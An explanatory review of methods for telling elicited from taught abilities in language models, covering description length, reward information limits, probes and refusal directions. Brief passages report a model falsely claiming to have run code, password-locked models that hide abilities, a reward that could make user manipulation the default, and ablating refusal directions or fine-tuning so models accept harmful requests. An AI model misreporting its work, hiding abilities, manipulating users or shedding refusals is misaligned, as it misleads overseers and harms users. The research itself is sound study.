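The lengths also leave out the code libraries that the scripts call, such as the one that runs the language model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat these as part of the machine, and concede that somebody could abuse the rule by hiding a solution in a library. They prove that changing the machine changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could easily be much larger than 4,358 bits. Two models can still be safely compared on the same machine, but the absolute figure applies only to Python with those libraries installed.

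Finally, the lengths measure the finished program and don't include the search for it. The adapters came from training on the full dataset, and the best prompts and training subsets came from trying many. To bring out the behavior, someone without the program would have to do that search too, which matters for questions of misuse.

### Reporting a curve that has no natural cut-off

Plotting performance against the number of examples, parameters or bytes gives a curve with no obvious point where elicitation ends and teaching begins. Neither a power law nor a logistic curve has a sharp bend that could mark one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they found no principled way to choose a program length and a score that together would count as "superficial", so they publish the whole curve. A single figure would be misleading because, in their GSM8K results, bringing out grade-school math in Olmo3-32B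 takes half a kilobyte if the standard is 72% and 150 kilobytes if it is 78%.

The absence of a corner would matter less if elicited and taught behaviors required very different amounts of information from training. *Bits That Count* (2026) measures the information a model absorbs in training and reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less than teaching a model to perform equally well, sometimes only a few bits from one example. If so, a cut-off anywhere in the gap would classify most behaviors the same way. But testers need controls to find where the gap lies for their own model and method.

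In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) look for hidden tendencies by fine-tuning a model on blatant examples of a behavior while updating only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. They divide the resulting score by the score at p = 100%. As controls, they repeat the procedure with models believed to lack the behavior, or with behaviors the model is believed to lack.

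One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. It made no such claims on the test prompts before fine-tuning. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger these claims, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of parameters trained, the false claims reached 0.64 of their level under full fine-tuning, while the other two behaviors stayed at 0.00. The model showed none of the three behaviors when too few parameters were trained and all three when every parameter was trained, so the difference appeared only in between.

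The model could presumably have written an angry reply all along, so how much it took to elicit each behavior here reflected the model's tendency toward that behavior, not its ability. When a behavior takes little to elicit, that can indicate either a strong tendency or an existing ability, depending on what the examples demonstrate.

In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B needed 15 to 25% of the trainable parameters to match the emotional distress it expressed after full fine-tuning, while in another 5% was enough. The controls needed more in both, so the comparison with controls was more consistent than the percentage itself. Kane and colleagues caution that they have not tested the method against other auditing methods in a realistic setting.

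A usable report of how much it takes to elicit a behavior gives the reference model, the method, the unit, the scores before training and after full fine-tuning, and several points on the curve of score against amount used. For the GSM8K result, it might read: "Pretrained Olmo3-32B reaches 72.2% with a program of at most 4,358 bits and 78.4% with at most 1.2 million, counting the Python script but not its libraries." It should also give the same curve for at least one control, such as an untrained model or a made-up skill of similar difficulty that cannot have been in the pretraining data. If the control needs about as much as the behavior does, a small amount is weak evidence that the model already had the behavior.

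## Measuring how much information training added

The length of a program measures how much information a tester has to supply, but a model may keep only part of that information. A thousand training examples might contain one new idea and a lot of wording that no model could predict. Donoway and colleagues define and analyze excess description length (EDL), which estimates how much information the model took from its training data and can use on new examples. A tester can compute EDL from an ordinary fine-tuning log and a test set.

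### Loss as code length

Fine-tuning software logs a loss for each example just before the model trains on it. In bits, the loss is the length of the correct answer after compression with the model, the same measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used for their stored examples. (Most software reports nats, and dividing by 0.693 gives bits.)

Donoway and colleagues explain the sum of these losses with an example. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Both have identical copies of the starting model and the training software. Alice compresses the first answer with the model and sends it to Bob, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on that answer. Both then train their copies on it, and Alice compresses the next answer with the updated model. When she finishes, Bob can build the same trained model without receiving any weights. The total length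 of what she sends is the sum of the losses during the first pass through the data.

That sum overstates what the model learned, because parts of each answer stay unpredictable even after training. If the trained model still needs 1 bit for each new answer, then about 1 bit of each training answer was detail of no use elsewhere. EDL subtracts this remainder:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.

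Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and each model's loss starts at 3 bits per example and ends at 1. The fast learner's loss falls evenly over the first 100 examples and then stays at 1, so its losses sum to 200 + 900 = 1,100 bits. Subtracting the final loss of 1 bit for each of the 1,000 examples gives an EDL of 100 bits. The slow learner's loss stays at 3 for 500 examples and falls evenly over the next 500, so its losses sum to 1,500 + 1,000 = 2,500 bits and its EDL is 1,500 bits. Scores before and after training would show the same improvement in both models, but the slow learner took in 15 times as much information. Its training looks like teaching, while the fast learner's looks like elicitation.

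### What can distort an EDL

The EDL depends heavily on how the tester trains the model. If the learning rate is too low, the fast learner's loss might take all 1,000 examples to fall, and the EDL would be 1,000 bits for the same model and data. Large batches can also raise the EDL, because the software scores a whole batch before it updates the model. With batches of 128, a model that needed only one example to drop from 3 bits to 1 would still have an EDL of 128 × 2 = 256 bits.

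Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence meaningful because some training methods do extract information more efficiently, and they advise testers to use the same method when comparing models. To support a claim about elicitation, a tester should also try several learning rates and batch sizes and report the smallest EDL among the runs that reach a given test loss, since poor settings can make elicitation look like new learning.

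Sampling error is a second problem, because the formula multiplies any error in the test loss by n. If the losses on single test examples have a standard deviation of 1 bit, the average over 1,000 test examples has a standard error of about 0.03 bits. Multiplied by 1,000 training examples, that is an error of about 32 bits, a third of the fast learner's EDL, and with 100,000 training examples it is about 3,200 bits. Measuring a small EDL therefore requires a small training set, a large test set, and several runs with the examples in different orders.

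The EDL also depends on what the tester counts as "new examples of the same kind". Raghavendra and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model on 100 recent news events. If the test questions are about those events, the EDL includes the facts that the model memorized. If they are about other events, the test loss hardly falls and the EDL is close to zero, although the model has learned something. Rare abilities can also have little effect on the EDL. A rule that saves 10 bits on a question but applies to only one question in 100 lowers the average test loss by just 0.1 bits, so a tester looking for a rare skill should train and test on questions that require it.

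### How EDL changes with the amount of data

A single EDL value isn't enough to tell whether a behavior was elicited or taught, so Donoway and colleagues measure the EDL per example for training sets of different sizes. This value falls steadily as the data grows if the behavior is being elicited, but may rise first if it is being taught.

They explain the rise with an idealized skill made up of K separate pieces. Each example shows one piece at random, and a piece that the model has seen saves it Δ bits whenever that piece comes up again. The expected EDL per example is then

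EDL/n = (KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

When the model has seen only a few pieces, most test questions are about pieces it hasn't seen, so the test loss barely changes. Each further example adds more than the one before it, until the examples start to repeat. The figure peaks at about 1,790 examples, when the model has seen roughly 83% of the pieces.

The table applies this formula to a skill with 100 pieces worth 2 bits each. For comparison, it includes a latent skill that takes 10 bits in total, which the model learns within the first ten examples. The last column combines the 100-piece skill with an answer format that takes another 20 bits, also learned within the first ten examples. All entries are in bits per example.

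| Training examples | Latent skill | Skill with 100 new pieces | The same new skill plus a format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2.09 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 179 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Most real tasks have such a format, for instance that every reply must end with "The answer is" and a number. Because a model learns the format before the skill, the EDL per example starts high and falls, as it does in elicitation. Donoway and colleagues call this a transient and expect the EDL per example to rise again once the model starts learning the skill. In the last column, though, the rise disappears, so it can be missing even when the model is learning a new skill. A format that accounts for 20 bits, against the skill's 200, is enough to make teaching look like elicitation on this plot. A tester can prevent this by scoring only the answer tokens or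 by showing the model the format beforehand, for example with worked examples in the prompt.

### Bits per trainable parameter

The size of the adapter a task needs also helps distinguish teaching from elicitation. The tester shrinks the adapter until it does noticeably worse than full fine-tuning, then divides the EDL by the adapter's parameter count. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters start to fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and at more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching.

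Suppose the EDL on some task is 5,000 bits. If fine-tuning elicited the skill, adapters should start to fall behind when they have between 50,000 and 500,000 parameters. If fine-tuning taught it, they should keep up until they have fewer than about 5,000.

Surprisingly, an adapter runs into trouble at very few bits per parameter when the model has little to learn. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The teaching threshold is close enough to that figure that lack of storage is a plausible cause. The elicitation threshold is 20 to 200 times lower, so it must have a different cause. Perhaps very small adapters are hard to train, or can't adjust the model in the right places. Donoway and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller amount of information that elicitation requires,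 and they list the theoretical basis of the thresholds as an open question. Until someone explains the thresholds, testers have little reason to trust them on kinds of tasks that nobody has measured.

### Shuffled answers and skills taught in advance

Two controls test whether EDL measures what it is defined to measure. In one, the researchers randomly shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched their questions, and EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts. If the answers are random choices among k options, the model needs log₂ k bits per answer both before and after training, however long it trains. So EDL does not simply measure training effort, and it does not count memorized answers.

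Shuffling also lets a tester measure what the format contributes, since shuffled answers keep the same layout and mix of values. If the real answers give an EDL of 300 bits and the shuffled ones 250, only about 50 bits come from the connection between questions and answers.

The other control is more informative because the researchers changed what the model already knew. Before measuring its EDL on the target task, they taught it a skill such as multiplication, written with operator symbols. A task that had shown the pattern of teaching then showed the pattern of elicitation, and the thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Since only the model's earlier training had changed, this is good evidence that the patterns reflect prior knowledge. It is less clear whether the patterns would reveal knowledge only distantly related to the task, which is the usual case when someone asks what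 a pretrained model can already do.

Donoway and colleagues' paper is theoretical and only previews these results, leaving the data behind the thresholds and controls to a companion paper. *Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, fits the description of that companion. The preview covers arithmetic and reasoning tasks on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and on TinyStories-1B. *Bits That Count* extends the findings to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, and uses EDL to predict when adapters will do worse than full fine-tuning. No other group has yet reported reproducing the thresholds, and all of this work concerns fine-tuning on demonstrations.

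### What a label can carry

The test loss can't be negative, so the EDL can't exceed the total code length of the answers. That total is an upper limit on what a model can absorb from a dataset, and a tester can compute it without knowing how well the training went. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by John Schulman and colleagues, puts the usual loss on language-model datasets at about 1 bit per token. At that rate, the 750,000 tokens of LIMA's examples contain at most about 750,000 bits, or 94 kilobytes, and much of that is choice of wording.

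A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit on average, but a single answer can carry more. In the earlier case, a learner rules out 1,023 of 1,024 possible rules after seeing one yes-or-no label. If only one of the rules predicts "yes", the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so a "yes" carries ten bits. A "no" is far more likely and carries about 0.001 bits, so the average is 0.011 bits. Donoway and colleagues are wrong to say that a label's mutual information with the rule (how much, on average, one reveals about the other) can exceed the label's entropy.

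Their practical point still holds after the correction. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find the right rule among 1,024 if each question splits the remaining rules in half, and the learner can then answer any number of new questions. A single short worked solution could also be enough to identify the rule, since it contains far more than ten bits. If the model already has the 1,024 rules from pretraining, fine-tuning has to supply only ten bits, but a model that has to build the rule from nothing needs as many bits as it takes to describe the rule.

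### What a pass/fail reward can carry

In RLVR, the checker gives the model a yes-or-no label for each attempt. If the model succeeds with probability p, the information in one reward is on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time. It is 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and zero if the model always fails.

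Schulman and colleagues apply this limit to policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. Each update is the product of two parts. One is a direction that would make the sampled response more likely, and the other is a number that gives how much better the reward was than the average. The model can compute the direction from its own response, so only the number depends on the checker. An update therefore can't reveal more about what the checker rewards than that number contains. In symbols,

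I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv)

G is the update, R is the unknown reward rule, and Adv is the advantage, a number computed from the rewards. Subtracting a group average, as GRPO does, adds no information, because the average comes from the same rewards.

In one of their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 math problems, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The smallest adapter they tried for this model had about 3 million parameters and learned as well as full fine-tuning. This agrees with the bound but is a weak test of it, since it shows only that 3 million parameters were enough. They also calculate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, made 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards carried at most about 660 kilobytes.

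These ceilings count attempts, which Lambert's inference from a few thousand problems did not, and they show how much new learning that inference leaves room for. The 320,000-bit ceiling is about 73 times the length of the program that raised pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72% on GSM8K. A run of this size could have taught a model many new techniques, though not English.

Real runs usually absorb less information than the ceiling allows. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post by bledden, compared supervised and reinforcement learning in 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorize one random value out of N. The number of examples needed didn't depend on N when the value itself was the training target, but grew in proportion to N when the model only got a right-or-wrong signal. With 1,024 values, even a learner that never repeats a wrong guess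 needs about 512 guesses on average to gain ten bits, or 0.02 bits per guess. The test is small and unreviewed, and memorizing a random value is about the worst case for learning from rewards, because a nearly correct guess gets no reward.

The philosopher Toby Ord applies the same limit in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimates that a model can learn up to 16 bits from each token early in pretraining and about 3 bits later on. In reinforcement learning, it may have to write 10,000 tokens, or a million on the longest tasks, to receive at most 1 bit. He guesses that reinforcement learning therefore produces deep but narrow skills, so a gain on one subject predicts less about other subjects than it did when gains came from pretraining. He adds that the bit counts are upper limits, not measurements, and that graded rewards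 for partial success might carry somewhat more information. Some bits are also worth more than others. For example, learning whether an attempt succeeded is usually more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *bits per sample* splits the comparison into two factors, the samples a model gets per unit of computing and the bits in each sample, and argues that reinforcement learning usually does worse on both. A reader replied on the podcast's site that a fair comparison has to average over the possible outcomes for both methods. If a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, learning which one is correct is worth 1.49 bits on average, while learning only whether its own guess was right is worth at most 1 bit. In general, learning the correct token is worth at least as much on average, because it also reveals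 whether the guess was right.

### Information that does not come from the reward

The one-bit limit covers what a model learns about which responses the checker accepts. It does not cover text from outside the model that an attempt may contain. Suppose a coding model reads the documentation for a software library released after its pretraining data ended, copies a ten-token function call into its program, and passes the tests. The update makes that call more likely in future. The reward carried at most 1 bit, but the call carried 30 bits if the model would have given each of its ten tokens a probability of 1/8 without the documentation.

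Search results, error messages and replies from other models can add information in the same way. This is a concrete reason for Li and Liu's view that tools and environments, more than the reward, let reinforcement learning create abilities. Anyone using the one-bit limit should therefore check whether the attempts contained outside text. If they did, adding the code length of that text under the reference model gives a safer ceiling.

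The amount of information added also depends on the training method. Schulman and colleagues note that their claim may hold only for policy gradient methods, and that a method that also trains the model to predict what it observes could learn much more from each attempt. Preference training gets at most 1 bit from each comparison if the model wrote both responses. If a person or a stronger model wrote the preferred response, the model can also learn from its text. The post *what if parameter updates were text* proposes replacing RLVR with training on written advice. A sentence of advice can carry dozens of bits, and people can read it to get an idea of what the update will do.

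### Why a few bits can change behavior greatly

A low ceiling on the information training added limits how much new knowledge or skill the model can have gained, but not how much its behavior can change. A model that replies in French once in 1,000 times needs about ten bits to make French its default, after which nearly every word it writes is different. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports large changes in test scores from training only 10 to 100 random parameters. In the reward experiment of Wang and colleagues, training with one score per answer made o3-mini broadly misaligned.

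Suppose a model manipulates the user in one reply out of 1,000, and a badly designed reward favors those replies. Each attempt then carries about 0.011 bits. Making manipulation the default takes ten bits, so fewer than 1,000 attempts could supply enough information. In a run with 320,000 attempts, that is about 0.3% of the training.

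## Probing the base model for the concepts that safety training uses

A few bits of information from training can make a model refuse dangerous requests only if the model can already tell which requests are dangerous. Otherwise, training must also supply the distinction, which takes far more information. A tester can look for the distinction inside the base model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to tell two kinds of input apart.

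### How to train and test a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in many models with 7 billion parameters. After each layer it holds several thousand numbers for every token, which researchers call activations. To probe for a concept, a tester can do the following:

1. Collect inputs of two kinds, such as harmful and harmless requests, true and false statements, or questions about known and unknown facts. For facts, the labels have to come from the model itself. A fact might count as known if the base model gives it correctly in most of 20 attempts.
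2. Run the base model on each input and record the activations at one layer and one token, usually the last.
3. Train the probe on some topics and measure its accuracy on others.
4. Run a control task, in which a high score would mean that the method is at fault.
5. Repeat the procedure on the post-trained model, and try the base model's probe on the post-trained model's activations.

The simplest probe needs only two averages:

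r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

Here h is the list of activations for one input, and r is the direction from the typical harmless input to the typical harmful one. The larger the product h·r, the more the input resembles the harmful group.

### True and false statements

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applied this method to simple statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's Instruct version and with a version that the Tülu 3 team had fine-tuned on demonstrations. They used six sets of statements, on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. For each set, they computed the direction from the other five and tested it on that set.

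The base model's probe scored 77 to 97% on the base model's own activations. It scored 81 to 99% on the Instruct model's activations, always within four points of the Instruct model's own probe. This is good evidence that post-training kept a distinction the base model already had.

The probe may detect the word the model is about to write rather than a general representation of truth. Every prompt contained four examples, each followed by TRUE or FALSE, and the probe read the activations at the point where the model had to supply the next label.

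Du and colleagues also copied activations between models to see whether activations from a true statement could change a model's answer about a false one. Copying from the base model to a post-trained model nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after post-training, which also adds new ones. A probe could transfer perfectly between the models even if post-training had added them.

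### Harmful requests, or requests from a different source

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, tested whether probes could tell harmful requests from ordinary ones in base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used two kinds of probe, a linear classifier and a neural network with one layer of 100 units. The probes were more than 95% accurate after the models' first few layers, and did about as well on base models as on chat models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining.

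One of their controls weakens this conclusion. The harmful requests came from three published test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had each written half of the ordinary ones. When Zhou and colleagues trained the probes to tell GPT-4's requests from Claude's, accuracy averaged about 95% across layers, even though the topics were similar and people could hardly tell the two sources apart. The probes in the main experiment could therefore have separated harmful from ordinary requests by their source, without using a concept of harm.

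Probe accuracy approached 80% after a single layer, which also suggests that the probes were using something simple, such as word choice. One layer can do little of the computation that an ethical judgment would require.

Other studies have the same weakness. Du and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of dangerous instructions, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses 450 requests from each. A tester can do better by having one person write matched pairs, such as "How do I kill the lights in my room?" and "How do I kill my roommate?"

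### When the probe does the learning

John Hewitt and Percy Liang raised a different objection in 2019: a flexible probe can learn a task from its own training data, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe and not the language model. To detect this, they invented control tasks, in which the probe learns to predict an arbitrary label for each word that stays the same wherever the word appears. The language model can't contain these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. A trustworthy probe does much better on the real task than on the control.

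Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, saw accuracy fall to about 50%, and concluded that the probes could not overfit. But if the labels of the held-out requests are random, every probe will score about 50% on them, even one that has memorized its entire training set. A proper control would give each topic an arbitrary label and test the probe on new requests about the same topics. Testing on unseen topics, as Du and colleagues did, also helps, because memorizing the training topics does not help a probe classify new ones.

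The shuffled test also gave an odd result: for some models, accuracy with the chat format was about 66%. Zhou and colleagues tentatively attribute this to those models' attention mechanism, but no mechanism can help to predict random labels. Unequal group sizes are a likelier cause. The scores for these models are all multiples of 1/225, which fits a test set of 30% of 750 examples, not 30% of the 500 they describe. If 500 of the 750 had the same label, a probe that always guessed that label would score about 67%.

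Tiago Pimentel and colleagues took the objection further in 2020. A model computes its activations from the input, so the activations can't contain more information about whether a request is harmful than the request itself does. Vergara-Browne and colleagues add that a transformer's activations in theory preserve everything in the input. A powerful enough probe could then detect harmful requests from any transformer's activations, even an untrained one's.

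A probe measures how easily a concept can be extracted, and the result means little without a comparison. It is useful to run the same probe on an untrained model and on a plain list of the words in each request. If the probe reaches 95% accuracy on the word list alone, the experiment shows nothing about the language model.

### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests without any safety training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models built on them. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%, while both refused only 3% of harmless requests. Safety training therefore elicited refusal in these models, since they could already refuse at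 the first attempt.

It is harder to say where the base models learned to refuse. Two of them, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have included its refusals. Readers of the post also pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered its pretraining data for unsafe text, and that the developers of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, had included instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models in its pretraining data. Base models like these may have learned behavior that other models acquired in post-training.

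The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, is a cleaner test because its web text predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, though in short, blunt sentences, while the chat model built on it gave long moral explanations. Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, had a refusal rate of 13%, which rose to 100% when the prompt opened with a description of a helpful and polite assistant. But with that prompt, Pythia often replied that it did not understand the request, and without the refusal rate for harmless requests under the same prompt, we can't tell whether it turned down everything.

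### Adding and removing a direction

A successful probe shows that a concept can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model uses the concept. For example, Zhou and colleagues' probes could tell GPT-4's questions from Claude's, but that is no reason to think the probed models answered them differently. To find out whether a model uses a direction in its activations, researchers change the activations along that direction and check whether the output changes.

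Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful requests to get a direction. Removing this direction made the models refuse far less, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. They then tested four of the corresponding base models and found that activations aligned with the chat model's direction on harmful requests, and much less on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues infer that safety training made use of a representation the base models already had.

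Kissane and colleagues tested the inference by intervening on the base models. Adding the direction raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, whether the direction came from the chat model or the base model. The result with the base model's direction matters because a chat model's direction could bring in something learned in post-training. Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals in base Qwen and Gemma but not in base LLaMA 1, so that model's refusals probably depend on something else.

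Du and colleagues tested the reverse transfer by computing a refusal direction in base Llama-3.1-8B and adding it to the post-trained models. The table gives the share of 100 harmless requests that each model then refused.

| Direction added | Base model | Tülu 3 fine-tuned model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| The model's own | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| The base model's | 59% | 85% | 8% |

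From this and similar results in other model families, Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. It does transfer poorly to the Instruct model, but its 85% effect in the Tülu model is substantial. The two post-trained models come from different developers, so the table can't show at which stage of training the direction changed.

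These results are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues, who found the chat model's direction active in the base model. Du and colleagues instead took the biggest difference between harmful and harmless requests in the base model, which had little effect in the Instruct model. Their base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so that difference may mostly reflect the requests' subject matter or source.

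Adding a large enough multiple of a direction can put the activations into a state that no ordinary input would produce, and the model's behavior in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Testers should therefore compare the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same size, and check that the model still writes sensibly about other subjects.

### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

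When a model refuses a harmful request, its activations reflect both the harmfulness of the request and the coming refusal, so it is hard to know which one a probe has detected. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using cases in which the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

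At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model accepted still resembled other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused resembled other harmless ones. The refused harmless requests came from a different dataset than the ordinary harmless ones, so source alone doesn't explain this grouping. At the last of the formatting tokens that follow the request in a chat prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model refused instead.

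In their causal test, they gave a model a harmless request, added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No", presumably because "No" resembles a refusal. If both directions represented the same concept, pushing along either would have changed the answer in the same way.

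Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not trained on, but those requests hardly moved along the harmfulness scale. So training can change what a model does about harm without changing how it represents harm, and safety training may teach a model to refuse in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues did not test base models, but an experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this account. They translated the activations of the middle layers directly into words. Harmful requests produced words such as "sorry" and "cannot" in chat models but no such pattern in base models, although the probes separated harmful from harmless requests equally well in both. This suggests that the base models already distinguished harmful requests but did not link that distinction to refusal. The doubt about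 what those probes detected still applies.

More recent work also casts doubt on whether a single direction accounts for refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The harmless requests that the model wrongly refused were mixed in with those it accepted, so the direction does not explain the wrong refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four distinct directions that produce refusals in different styles. A tester who finds one direction in a base model may therefore have found only part of what a chat model uses to refuse.

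### What retraining the output layer can supply

A language model's output layer converts the last layer's activations into a score for each possible next token. It is linear, so it works like a probe whose labels are the tokens in the vocabulary. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) retrained only the output layer of a base model to match the chat model's predictions. They call the effects of post-training that this reproduces superficial knowledge, and the rest deep knowledge.

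| LLaMA 2 model | Math (GSM8K) | Truthful and informative (TruthfulQA) | Unsafe answers (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| 7B base, new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B base, new output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

The new output layer supplied the whole safety gain and, by Chen and colleagues' averages, 58% of the gain in math and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. The safety result suggests that the base model's final activations already distinguish dangerous requests clearly enough for a linear layer to begin a refusal. However, AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a layer that also refused many harmless ones would get the same score. The gains in math and truthfulness do show that the layer did not refuse everything.

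A change can be "superficial" in this sense and still add knowledge that the base model lacked. The output layer of the 7B model has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, about 131 million, which is enough to store a great deal of information. Chen and colleagues copied the chat model's predictions to avoid adding outside knowledge, but those predictions reflect whatever post-training taught the chat model as well as whatever it elicited.

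The label "deep" also doesn't imply that post-training taught the model something new. In Chen and colleagues' example of a deep failure, a model with the new output layer set up a shopping problem correctly but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. The base model might still get the sum right in some attempts, in which case post-training only made it more reliable.

### Knowledge that a linear probe misses

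A linear probe can also miss knowledge that a model has. Suppose a model has one direction for whether a sentence contains "not" and another for whether the claim without the "not" is correct. A sentence is true when exactly one of these conditions holds. For example, "Paris is not in Spain" is true because it contains "not" and the claim that Paris is in Spain is wrong. If the four combinations are equally common, a linear probe that uses only these two directions can score at most 75%, while a small neural network can score 100%.

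A tester can also miss a concept by reading the activations at the wrong token. In the chat models that Zhao and colleagues studied, harmfulness was clearest at one token and refusal a few tokens later, so a tester who read only the later token could have missed harmfulness. If a problem takes several steps, the answer may not exist in the activations until the model has written out the steps.

A linear probe's failure to find a concept in the base model is therefore weak evidence that post-training taught it. A neural network probe may find what the linear probe missed, but it needs a control task because it is also more able to learn the concept from its own training data. If the neural network fails too, sampling the base model many times or fine-tuning it on a few examples is a better test, because both let the model use the concept in whatever form it is stored.

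## Checking the measures on models whose abilities are known

People outside the developer usually can't check the results of pass@k, elicitation cost, EDL and probes, because they don't know what the pretraining data contained. Researchers therefore test these measures on models built to have known abilities. Some control what a model learns before post-training, so they know an ability is absent. Others train a capable model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, so they know an ability is present but hidden. A sound measure should indicate teaching when post-training adds the absent ability, and elicitation when it brings back the hidden one.

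### Invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that alter a string of letters. One removes the vowels, and another drops any letter that repeats the one before it. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, so no model could have learned from the web what func_16 does.

The team first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time. They showed the model a function's code and had it work out the output for many strings. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on these roughly 116,000 examples. From then on they hid the code and used reinforcement learning, rewarding only a correct final string. They built the training problems from one group of functions and the test problems from another, so no test problem repeated a combination from training.

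Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on two nested functions and near zero on three or more. When the training problems included two nested functions, accuracy on three rose from 5% to around 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. The team also fine-tuned the same starting model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems, but that version reached only 15% on two functions and never more than 2.6% on three. In this experiment, the gains on deeper nesting therefore required both nested training problems and reinforcement learning.

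The pass@k curves depended on the difficulty of the problems. With one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found in math. With five nested functions, the trained model's lead widened from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that the shrinking gaps in earlier work come partly from testing on problems that the base model could already solve, where there is little for training to teach. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can hide a gain on the hard ones. They call this the "reranking illusion". The argument fits the MATH500 results, where the base model could solve nearly all the problems.

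It is less certain that the ability to nest functions was absent at the start. Llama 3.1 had seen a great deal of code in pretraining, so it could probably follow nested calls. The team then fine-tuned it on about 116,000 solutions to problems with only one function each, which may have taught it to stop after one. The errors are consistent with this: on three-function problems, more than half of the starting model's responses ignored the nesting entirely. If the fine-tuning had suppressed an older ability, reinforcement learning partly restored that ability rather than teaching a new one. The team could have tested this by giving the model the code of every function and asking it to evaluate nested calls, before and after the single-function training.

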